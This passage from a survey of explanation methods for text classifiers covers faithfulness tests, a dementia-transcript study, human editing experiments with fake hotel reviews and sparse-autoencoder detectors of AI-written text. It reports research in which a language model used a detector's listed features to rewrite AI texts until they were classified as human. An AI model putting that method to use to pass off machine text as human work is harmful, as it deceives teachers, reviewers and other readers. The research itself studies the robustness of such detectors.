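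HETA takes substantial time and memory. On GPT-J, it took 455 seconds per 1,000 texts. Replacing the second derivatives with squared gradients cut this to 240 seconds but lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds. For long texts, Pramanik and colleagues recommend an approximation that works on overlapping windows and keeps only the largest components of the second derivatives. It halves the time and lowers the score by a few hundredths.

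### Keeping the same amount of text

HETA's strongest results come from a softer erasure test. The test keeps each token at random with a probability equal to its score, rather than removing the top tokens outright, so a token with a score of 0.9 stays in nine out of ten versions on average. Soft-NS is high if the output stays close to the original when high-scoring tokens tend to remain, and Soft-NC is high if the output changes a lot when those tokens tend to be removed. On one task with Llama-3.1-70B, HETA had a Soft-NC of 9.9, and no other method got above 1.6.

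Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these measures. Suppose one method gives the tokens of "not a good film" scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.25. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 2.4 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.74. The first will tend to get a better Soft-NS only because it keeps more of the text.

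In their test on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, most gradient methods kept about 20, and value zeroing kept 8. Value zeroing blanks each token's value vector and measures the effect. On the uncontrolled Soft-NS, random scores ranked second out of eight methods.

The remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π. In the example, α = ½ turns the second set of scores into the first, so the two methods get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

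The control changed the ranking. On the IMDb reviews, random scores fell from second place to last on Soft-NS, while last-layer attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two. Without the control, the best score had been more than four times the worst, but with it the best was at most about a third higher. Averaged over five datasets, no method was clearly best on Soft-NS. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on Soft-NC for both models they tested, but they had used the same measures to choose one of its settings for each dataset. HETA's large leads come from the uncontrolled versions, so it isn't clear how much of them would remain with the control.

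The control doesn't correct for the holes, as some of the other results show. On single sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first on the controlled Soft-NC with one model and second with the other. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing random tokens changed one model's output about 1.9 times as much as blanking the entire input did. Blanking the input removes all the evidence, so the measure must also reflect something other than lost evidence. On Soft-NS, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need the context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly.

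### Detecting dementia from transcripts

A poor score on an erasure test is therefore hard to interpret, but it can still be a warning. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied deletion and insertion to classifiers that try to detect dementia from transcribed speech. The test data were transcripts of 48 people, half with dementia, describing a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy steals cookies while a woman washes dishes.

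The classifiers were fine-tuned BERT models, not decoders, but one of them uses an idea from prompting. The sentence "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank are added to the transcript, and the word BERT predicts for the blank, such as "healthy" or "dementia", is the classification. Over five training runs, this classifier was right 82.9% of the time. Two ordinary classifiers, one of which also had the added sentence in its input, were each right 80.8% of the time, a difference of one person out of 48.

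The team used integrated gradients to find the words that pushed the prompted classifier towards predicting dementia. The top five were "reach", "out", "something", "anything" and "cookies". The words that counted most against dementia included "okay", "lid", "guess" and "curtains". Most of these words describe the drawing or are common in any conversation. "Uh" counted against dementia, although earlier research has linked such fillers to cognitive impairment.

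A second method, SHAP, highlighted the same kinds of words but often gave individual words a different sign. Of the 20 words in the team's two lists, 11 had the same sign under both methods, about what chance would produce. "Cookies" counted towards dementia with integrated gradients and against it with SHAP. Within the SHAP results, "reach" counted towards dementia and "reaching" against it.

In the erasure tests, the team masked the words with the highest scores for dementia and then restored them. The table gives the average effect on the predicted probability of dementia, in percentage points. If the scores are faithful, every number should be positive.

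| Classifier | Test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Prompted | Insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
| Ordinary | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary | Insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary, with added sentence | Deletion | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary, with added sentence | Insertion | 2.8 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

The prompted classifier failed the test. Restoring the half of the words that supposedly pointed most towards dementia lowered the probability of dementia by 9 points. The ordinary classifiers passed, though deleting words had little effect on them. One of these was also given the added sentence, so the sentence's wording can't be the whole explanation. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect the step in which BERT fills the blank, which combines evidence from the transcript, the prompt and the possible answers that may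 not divide neatly among words.

The details of the insertion test are unclear. By the paper's definition, restoring the masked words reverses the deletion, so the two tests should give identical numbers. They don't, so the insertion test presumably started from a transcript with more of its words masked. The tests also include no random ranking for comparison, and the objection about holes applies to transcripts with half their words masked. That objection applies less to the small effects at 5%, and the prompted classifier did worst there too.

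The prompted classifier was right about four times out of five on descriptions of this one drawing. But if it flagged a patient and highlighted "reach" and "cookies", a clinician would learn nothing about the patient from those words, and could not even assume that they had raised the predicted probability. That assumption is safer for the ordinary classifiers, but a word can still change their predictions without being a symptom, because a classifier trained on 108 transcripts of the same task can easily pick up chance differences in which parts of the drawing people mentioned.

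Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn against treating such highlights as clinical reasons. They suggest looking instead at properties of the whole transcript, such as how informative it is, how specific its words are and how well it is organised. Researchers could change one of these properties in a transcript and see whether the prediction changes.

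## Fake hotel reviews: what explanations let people do

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to do editing similar to what a program does in erasure tests. Participants studied a classifier that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake, then had to predict its labels and reword reviews to change those labels. People should get better at these tasks if an explanation has taught them how the classifier works.

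### Why the task is hard for people

The reviews come from a collection that Ott, Choi and colleagues started in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They paid online workers a dollar each to write a realistic, positive fake review, as if for a boss in a hotel's marketing department. The genuine reviews are five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. Negative reviews, added later, brought the total to 1,600.

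Three students who judged 160 of the original reviews got 62%, 57% and 53% right. They mistook too many fake reviews for real ones, and one student called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. Arora and colleagues put human accuracy at about 60%, while their logistic regression on TF-IDF features got 87.8% right and their fine-tuned BERT got 89.8%.

Classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews use patterns that few readers would notice. For example, the word "Chicago" makes a classifier more likely to label a review fake. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, explain that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. The task suits an experiment on explanations because participants have few intuitions about which reviews are fake. With film reviews, anyone who knows that "dull" is a criticism can guess many of a sentiment classifier's answers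 without knowing anything about the classifier.

### Guessing and editing

Each of the 173 participants worked through 30 reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed the classifier's label. Then they saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and had three minutes to flip the label by editing the review. The confidence updated as they typed. Edits could not change the writer's experience of the hotel, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly.

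People saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Explanations appeared only on the training reviews, after the person had guessed. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had shown people all the examples before testing them, and some struggled to remember what they had learned.

Two groups worked with the word-count classifier, one without explanations and one with highlights that showed the classifier's own weights. Five groups worked with BERT. One had no explanations, one had highlights from LIME, and one had highlights from integrated gradients. For the other two, Arora and colleagues trained a linear student model, a word-count classifier that imitates BERT. They downloaded 13,700 more TripAdvisor reviews, had BERT label them, and fitted the student to BERT's labels. One group saw highlights based on the student's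 weights. The other saw the same highlights plus a list of global cue words, the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

The table gives percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Flipped in training | Flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, none | 53.1 (50.0–57.0) | 8.2 (5.4–11.6) | 15.0 (10.8–19.4) |
| Word counts, own weights | 54.5 (51.0–58.0) | 36.7 (24.8–49.3) | 16.0 (10.8–21.6) |
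| BERT, none | 57.1 (54.0–61.0) | 15.0 (11.6–18.8) | 12.4 (7.6–18.1) |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 (53.0–60.0) | 14.4 (10.5–19.5) | 7.7 (4.4–11.3) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 (54.0–60.0) | 23.6 (19.4–28.0) | 13.6 (8.2–19.3) |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5 (57.0–64.0) | 32.2 (27.1–37.3) | 21.3 (15.7–27.4) |
| BERT, student's weights and cue words | 55.7 (51.0–60.0) | 40.6 (32.0–49.6) | 31.6 (23.2–40.8) |

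No explanation significantly improved people's guesses for either classifier. For the word-count classifier, the estimated gain was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7, so a large benefit is unlikely.

In the editing task, by contrast, people who had the word-count classifier's weights highlighted on screen flipped its prediction on more than four times as many reviews as the group without them. Once the highlights were removed, the two groups flipped about equally many. The paper also reports a small lasting effect on the classifier's confidence, but its text and table differ on how certain this is. The text gives an extra reduction of 3.0 points, significant at the 5% level, while the table gives 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, significant only at the 10% level. The table's more cautious reading is safer because the interval includes zero.

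With BERT, integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were visible, but neither it nor LIME helped at test time. People did follow LIME's highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of LIME's highlights 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients and 47% for the student's weights. But replacing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than replacing those highlighted by the other two methods.

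Arora and colleagues estimate that, compared with no explanation, the cue words raised the share of test reviews flipped by 18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6) and lowered confidence by 14.3 points more (8.7 to 19.9). The student's weights without the list of cue words raised the share flipped by 7.3 points, but the interval (−0.8 to 15.4) includes zero. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the list.

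A list of 40 words is easier to remember or write down than highlights scattered over 20 reviews. It also suggests words to add, whereas highlights mark only words already in the text. At test time, 18% of the insertions contained a cue word. No group saw a list of the word-count classifier's strongest words, which might have worked just as well for that classifier, so the results don't show that BERT is easier to manipulate than a model with readable weights.

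### Earlier and later guessing tests

Hase and Bansal had also found little benefit for text. They tested five explanation methods with 32 students, who guessed how a neural network would classify sentences from film reviews. LIME raised their accuracy by 1.0 ± 9.6 points. For a model that predicted income from a table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 ± 8.8 points. The interval for text is wide enough to include a useful effect, so Arora and colleagues' narrower intervals are stronger evidence.

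One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how a local explanation can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave each of the five words it selected a weight below 0.04, which suggests that no small edit would change the classification. But replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" made it negative. After seeing explanations, people predicted this change in only 7 of 13 responses.

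Some newer studies ask people to guess a text's label while showing them the explanation for that same text. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) shows them bars for how much each concept contributed to the classification. The bars may give the answer away, so this tests whether people can read an explanation more than whether they have learned how the classifier treats other texts. Other researchers replace human participants with language models to save money. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations.

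### Readable weights are still hard to use

Guessing a linear model's label takes much more knowledge than finding a useful edit, which may be why people who had seen the model's weights could not predict its answers. Suppose someone remembers that "Chicago" adds 0.5 to the log-odds of fake and "my" adds 0.4. A new review contains both, so they guess fake. If the review's other 100 words contribute −0.02 each on average, the total is −1.1 and the model calls the review genuine with 75% confidence. The person remembered both weights correctly, but two weights were too little of the sum to predict the label. Knowing one weight is still enough to choose an edit. Mentioning Chicago in a review that doesn't yet name the city adds 0.5 whatever the other words are. If that review's total was −1.1, the model's confidence that it is genuine drops from 75% to 65%.

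Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that even eight weights can be too many. They asked people to guess the prices a linear model would predict for New York apartments. The model used two or eight features, and its weights were visible or hidden. People guessed best when they saw two weights. When they saw eight, they guessed worse than when the weights were hidden, although the team made this comparison only after seeing the data. People who saw the weights were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on odd apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out what was odd, so the team suspects the weights had overloaded people with information.

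*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features shown affected how well people could pick the more accurate of two models. But a hotel-review classifier has far more than eight weights, and the fake reviews in the original collection average 116 words.

A word's weight can also mislead readers when the word often appears with others. Suppose that "husband", "wife" and "vacation" each have a weight of +1.2 towards fake, and "my" has a weight of −0.2. If "my" usually comes before one of those nouns, most reviews that contain it will still lean towards fake, because each pair adds 1.0. Someone who remembers only that "my" counts towards genuine will usually guess wrong. The weight correctly describes the effect of removing "my" alone, but it is a poor guide to how the model labels reviews that contain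 the word. Neither study tested how much this matters in practice.

Arora and colleagues' test measures what people retain after 20 examples, but people arguably don't need to remember a transparent model's weights. With the full list, a person or a spreadsheet can add them up and get the model's label every time. In *CoAX* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions from tables of numbers, and those who could see bars for each feature's contribution learned to add up the bars or compare the largest ones. Remembering the weights matters for a moderator who has to anticipate a filter's mistakes, but much less for an auditor. Verma's audit of fake-news classifiers, for instance, didn't require anyone to memorise them.

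The hotel study shows that publishing a model's weights is not enough to make its behaviour predictable to its users. This doesn't refute Rudin's case for readable models, and her preference for models with few features looks sensible here, provided that such a model is accurate enough for the task.

### A useful imitation of BERT

The student model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them BERT labelled fake. The reviews came from TripAdvisor, so most were presumably genuine. If BERT labelled 90% of them genuine, a rule that labels every review genuine would agree with it 90% of the time. The editing results are better evidence that the student captured something about BERT, because the student's cue words helped people change BERT's labels.

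The editing task avoided Rudin's objection that users can't tell where a surrogate model is wrong, because users could test each cue word on BERT. If a word didn't change BERT's confidence, they tried another, so a wrong hint wasted only a few seconds. When a website removes a guest's genuine review, the guest can't check the explanation this way. If the student model classifies that review as genuine, its highlights can't explain why BERT classified it as fake. Even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons. The student is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about BERT in general, but a poor basis for telling someone why BERT made a particular decision.

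In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much less an explanation helps people when it is slightly wrong. They used 200 participants and artificial curves instead of text. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map showed participants where to look. To make the explanation slightly wrong, the researchers shifted the heat map so that only part of it covered the right stretch.

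| Part of the heat map in the right place | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Random guessing gets 50%, so most of the benefit was gone when explanations were 70% correct. People's accuracy could have dropped by anything from almost 15 points to nothing when explanations went from 100% to 85% correct. The student's 88.2% isn't directly comparable with these levels, because it is the share of whole reviews on which two models agree, whereas Baer and colleagues made every explanation in a group wrong by the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the student is accurate enough, but it suggests that people can lose most of the benefit of an explanation that is still largely right.

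### Help with judging the reviews

People may also want explanations to help them decide for themselves whether a review is fake. Lai and Tan (2018) tested this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, using the same collection and a linear word-count classifier that was right 87% of the time. Without help, people got 51.1% right. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing the classifier's label, helped only slightly. Showing the label alone raised accuracy to 61.9%, and showing both the label and the highlights raised it to 72.5%.

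The highlights seem to have worked largely by persuading people to follow the label. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyzes these data and estimates that highlights added 10 points to people's accuracy (7 to 13), while highlighting random words added 7 (3 to 10). When a classifier is right far more often than its users, almost anything that makes them trust it will improve their decisions, but the same trust would do harm if the classifier were wrong more often than they were. Guo and colleagues also cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations gave no significant improvement on average.

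Lai, Liu and Tan compared highlights from different classifiers without showing the classifiers' labels. People judged the reviews best with highlights from a linear classifier, less well with LIME highlights for BERT, and worst with highlights from BERT's attention weights. This was despite BERT being more accurate than the linear classifier, at 90.9% against 86.3%. The ranking fits the hotel-editing result that a linear model's words were the most useful. However, the linear and LIME highlights used red for fake and green for genuine, so people could have worked out the classifier's label by comparing the colours, whereas the attention highlights had only one colour. In a separate experiment with the linear classifier, two-colour highlights raised people's accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, while one-colour highlights brought no significant gain.

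Even when the highlights came from the linear classifier, all 12 participants who saw them in an interview study said they didn't understand why those words suggested a review was genuine or fake, and some just memorised the words.

### Explanations that people prefer

Written explanations can supply the missing reasons, and people like them. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare word highlights with written explanations of why a system had marked product reviews as real or fake. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), the average was 1.3 for understandability and 1.2 for trust. One written explanation described it as a contradiction that a reviewer had bought a toy as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

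A trained classifier produced the highlights, but a language model wrote the reasons. Naveed and colleagues prompted the model to classify each review itself as real or fake and to justify its answer with the kinds of cues that people mention in interviews, such as a promotional tone. The prompt did not tie these reasons to the words the classifier had used. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness. The explanations also repeat cues that people already rely on, and people judging the hotel reviews unaided did little better than chance.

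Ratings are a weak substitute for testing what people can do. In this study, satisfaction and understandability scores correlated at about 0.99, so participants were probably reporting one general impression. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the classifier's output. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings rose with accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct, so people's ratings of flawed explanations didn't reliably show whether they had understood the model.

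## AI-text detectors rebuilt from labelled concepts

If an AI-text detector flags a student's essay as a chatbot's work, the student needs reasons that a person can check and that actually produced the verdict. Written reasons with no tie to what the classifier used, like those in the study of product reviews, would not help. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) try to provide reasons that meet both requirements in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They split a network's vectors into thousands of features, have a language model describe each one, and train a simple classifier on the features with the best descriptions.

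### Three topics in two dimensions

Many dimensions of a transformer's vectors respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, it could store three topics in two dimensions by using directions 120 degrees apart.

| Topic | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
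|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first dimension responds to all three topics, so it has no sensible name. One can still work out the topic by taking the dot product of a vector with each topic's direction and setting negative results to zero. A token about football has the vector (1, 0), which gives dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, leaving 1 for football and 0 for the others.

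This works only if few features are active at once. A token about both football and law has the vector (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives each of those two topics 0.5 instead of 1. A token about all three topics has the vector (0, 0), just like a token about none of them. Networks can tolerate such errors because most features are absent from most tokens.

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large number of vectors. Its encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list of features h, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

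h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Minimizing reconstruction error alone would not give a readable answer. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so (1, 0) equals one part football, but also two parts football plus one part law and one part cooking. Both have zero reconstruction error. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training pushes toward the first. Other designs drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of features to be active.

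Sparse features may not match the concepts people use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the autoencoder cannot reliably separate two concepts through reconstruction if they always occur together in the training texts.

### Building the detector

Dugan and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google whose vectors have 2,304 numbers. Their detector works as follows.

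1. Gemma reads the text, and the program records every token's vector at layers 7, 13, 17 and 22.
2. A separate autoencoder for each layer turns each vector into 16,384 features. On average, fewer than 75 of them are active at a given token.
3. Maximum pooling keeps the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the text. Four layers give 65,536 features per text.
4. For each feature, the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives ten snippets in which the feature is active to different degrees or not at all. Marks show where it is active. Gemini writes a description of at most 20 words.
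5. Gemini then receives only the description and 50 snippets, and guesses how strongly the feature is active in each. The rank correlation between the guesses and the true values is the description's score.
6. The program discards every feature with a score of 0.7 or less.
7. A logistic regression learns weights for the remaining features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

Steps 4 to 6 happen only once, before the final training. To classify a new text, the detector multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results, just as a word-count classifier does. In one example, with a stricter cut-off of 0.85, the detector classified Llama 3's comment on a newborn's blood test. Features that pointed to AI added 3.10 to the log-odds, those that pointed to a human author subtracted 1.54, and the bias added 0.61. The detector gave an 89% probability that AI had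 written the comment.

Rudin's objection to surrogate models doesn't apply to this sum, because the labelled features are the classifier's only inputs and don't approximate another model's decision. But only this last step is readable. Gemma and the autoencoders still compute the feature values, and a reader has to rely on the descriptions to know what those values mean.

The team built three versions. For the first, they fine-tuned Gemma to detect AI text and then trained the autoencoders further on the fine-tuned model's vectors. They left Gemma unchanged for the other two. The second version uses Google's released autoencoders as they are. For the third, the team trained those autoencoders further on Gemma's vectors for the detection texts.

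### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

The training data were about 611,000 English texts written by people and some 40 language models, taken from a shared task at the COLING conference. The team compared their detectors with the fine-tuned Gemma and with a logistic regression on more than 930 stylistic features, such as punctuation, parts of speech and function words. Familiar texts come from the same pool as the training data but were held out of training. The COLING test set and RAID, a separate benchmark, contain texts from other sources and models, although some of the same kinds of text appear in the training data.

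AUC, also used in the hospital study, is here the chance that a detector scores an AI text higher than a human one. "Caught" is the share of AI texts that a detector flags when its cut-off is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of human texts. All figures are percentages. The labelled concepts are the features that score above 0.7.

| Detector | Familiar texts, AUC | COLING test, AUC | COLING test, caught | RAID, AUC | RAID, caught |
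|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic features | 81.9 | 77.7 | 33.6 | 77.5 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 99.8 | 85.6 | 53.2 | 93.6 | 74.9 |
| Labelled concepts, fine-tuned Gemma | 99.2 | 82.4 | 49.1 | 92.0 | 64.5 |
| Labelled concepts, original Gemma, released autoencoders | 95.2 | 88.2 | 61.3 | 93.0 | 78.6 |
| Labelled concepts, original Gemma, further-trained autoencoders | 96.9 | 95.3 | 89.2 | 94.5 | 84.4 |

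On familiar texts, the fine-tuned network's labelled concepts performed almost as well as the network itself. Both did much worse on the COLING test set, where the labelled concepts from the original Gemma did best. The network seems to have learned cues during fine-tuning that don't carry over to new sources.

At low false-positive rates, the labelled-concept detector is weaker than its AUC suggests. On RAID, its AUC is less than two points below that of the fine-tuned network, but it catches only 64% of AI texts at a low false-positive rate, compared with the network's 75%. Low rates matter most in practice, since even a 5% rate would mean falsely accusing 50 of every 1,000 honest students. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the logistic regression misses combinations of features. Using all the features, with or without good descriptions, they replaced it with an ensemble of decision trees,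 and the share caught on RAID rose from 61.5% to 71.3%. With only the labelled features, however, the same change lowered the share from 64.5% to 54.8%, so missed combinations explain at most part of the weakness.

Trees helped the stylistic features more. On familiar texts their AUC rose from 81.9 to 93.1, and on the COLING test set they detected 53.8% of AI texts, slightly more than the fine-tuned network. Much of the readable features' apparent weakness therefore came from the classifier that combined them. In the German translation study, by contrast, a more flexible classifier had not improved results with the hand-made features.

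Discarding poorly described features can also weaken a detector. With the released autoencoders, the cut-off lowered AUC on the COLING test set from 94.2 to 88.2 and the share of AI text caught from 82% to 61%, because some of the best evidence was in features that Gemini could not describe well. Dugan and colleagues say that the cut-off does little harm on unfamiliar texts, but this is true only of the further-trained autoencoders.

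The detectors that did best on new texts differ from the fine-tuned network in both using sparse features and leaving Gemma unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that sparse features generalise better than ordinary vectors. A logistic regression on the original Gemma's ordinary vectors would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 two-class tasks with Gemma-2-9B. They tested whether adding sparse features to a set of five standard methods for classifying ordinary vectors improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked a classifier on sparse features for only 14 tasks, and average test accuracy was slightly lower when that option was available. Sparse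 features didn't help with scarce data, unequal classes or wrong labels either. The team also altered the test texts of eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these texts, the sparse features often did worse than plain logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token's vector from one layer, whereas the detectors pool over all tokens in four layers, so the results don't strictly conflict. Dugan and colleagues accept that classifiers on sparse features are no more accurate than classifiers on ordinary vectors, and argue that their main benefit is readability. The detectors' value therefore depends mainly on how well people can read them.

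### What gives a peer review away

The team also trained detectors on reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. These reviews were very easy to classify. Even the stylistic features reached an AUC of 100 (rounded) and caught every GPT-4o review at a false-positive rate of 1%. An auditor can learn very little from such a score about whether the detector relies on something sensible, but the labelled concepts give some idea. The table shows some of the strongest concepts from the fine-tuned network, with the number of human and AI reviews in which each was active.

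| Concept, as described by Gemini (shortened) | Points to | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | AI | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | AI | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Review feedback or peer-review decisions | AI | 229 | 96,612 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See" used to refer the reader elsewhere | Human | 42,744 | 755 |
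| "Seem" used to express an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |

Some of these differences are plausibly habits of style, such as people's tendency to hedge their opinions and refer the authors to a particular page. Others are formatting, which a chatbot's maker could change in the next version or a cheating reviewer could remove in seconds.

Results on other chatbots suggest that such cues are fragile. Detectors trained on Llama's reviews were also tested on reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro, again at a false-positive rate of 5%. The fine-tuned network caught 34% and its labelled-concept version caught 30%. The detector using stylistic features caught 79%, and the one using labelled concepts from the original Gemma, with further-trained autoencoders, caught 94%.

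On the general texts, the strongest concepts in the detector that uses the released autoencoders include HTML code and software licences. Neither has much to do with how language models write, so the detector had probably learned which sources in the training data contained more AI text. An auditor can read the list of concepts and delete any that look like shortcuts. Dugan and colleagues argue that a quirk which AI text shows consistently across contexts is reasonable evidence. They would let the auditor judge each case, whereas some researchers recommend removing all formatting cues.

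### What the descriptions leave out

One of the strongest signs of AI in the table is a feature described as "review feedback or peer-review decisions", with a score of 0.87. All the texts are peer reviews, so the description fits the human-written ones equally well, but the feature was active in only 229 of those. It must respond to something narrower, perhaps a typical way of stating a recommendation. The description therefore wouldn't tell someone why the detector flagged their review.

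The scoring procedure can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gemini is given snippets with a word marked, and in snippets where the feature is inactive, the program marks a word at random. A random word rarely fits the description, so Gemini can do well by checking only whether the marked word fits. It rarely has to recognise a word that fits but leaves the feature inactive. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs in any other context in the data, a description that mentions only the name gets a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the feature's activity. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

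In the newborn blood test example, one feature supplied 2.10 of the 3.10 points for AI. Gemini had described it as filler text that AI models use when declining personal questions. The words that activated it included "Please note that", which does sound like a chatbot, but the text was giving medical information.

Descriptions can also be too similar to tell features apart. In one of the detectors for general texts, a feature described as the phrase "such as" adds 0.49 to the log-odds of AI on average, while another, described as "such as" used to introduce examples, subtracts 1.23. Somebody who reads that "such as" counted against them can't tell what they should have written instead. There are also too many features to read easily. In the most accurate detector for unfamiliar texts, about 100 features with non-zero weights are active in an average document, and people in the apartment-price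 study had struggled with eight.

To test whether the descriptions are good enough to act on, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. If the description is right, the log-odds should change by about as much as the feature contributed. For peer reviews, the rank correlation between the change and the contribution was about 0.8, and the change had the expected sign for 89% to 99% of features. For general texts, the correlations were between 0.41 and 0.62, and the change had the expected sign for 60% to 81% of features, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the general features respond to full stops or the ends of sentences, which a rewrite can hardly remove, so these figures may underestimate how good the descriptions are.

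Listing a detector's reasons can also help people evade it. The team had Gemini edit whole AI texts to make the detector classify them as human. With general advice on how to avoid sounding like AI, Gemini succeeded on 11% to 21% of the general texts, depending on the detector. When the prompt gave it the strongest features, their descriptions, the passages that activated them and a target score, it succeeded on 27% to 34% in one attempt and 53% to 63% in up to three. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the descriptions alone. On peer reviews, the detector with further-trained autoencoders still classified about 80% of the texts as AI after three attempts. Its evidence is spread over so many features that editing for the ten strongest in each direction leaves much of it unchanged.

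### Scores that random networks also get

A good description score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random parameters. They had a language model describe a sample of features and scored the descriptions. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained network and the random copies overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

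The likely reason is that even a random network starts from the same vector every time the word "thorough" appears. An autoencoder can detect that regularity, and "the word 'thorough'" is an easy description to write and test. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The scores separated trained from random networks better in smaller models. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but recommend comparing them with those of a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

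This criticism matters less for the detector than for research into what language models have learned, because "thorough" is readable evidence wherever it comes from. But the criticism does raise the question of whether the detector needs a two-billion-parameter language model to find it. Many of the strongest concepts are single words or punctuation marks, and a word-count classifier could weight "thorough" and "potential" directly. The stylistic features include function words and transition words but not ordinary vocabulary, so without a word-count classifier in the comparison, one can't tell how much of the labelled concepts' lead comes from anything more abstract than vocabulary.

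### A concept at a token

Unlike an attribution, an accurately labelled concept shows whether the model detected negated praise or just the words "not" and "good".

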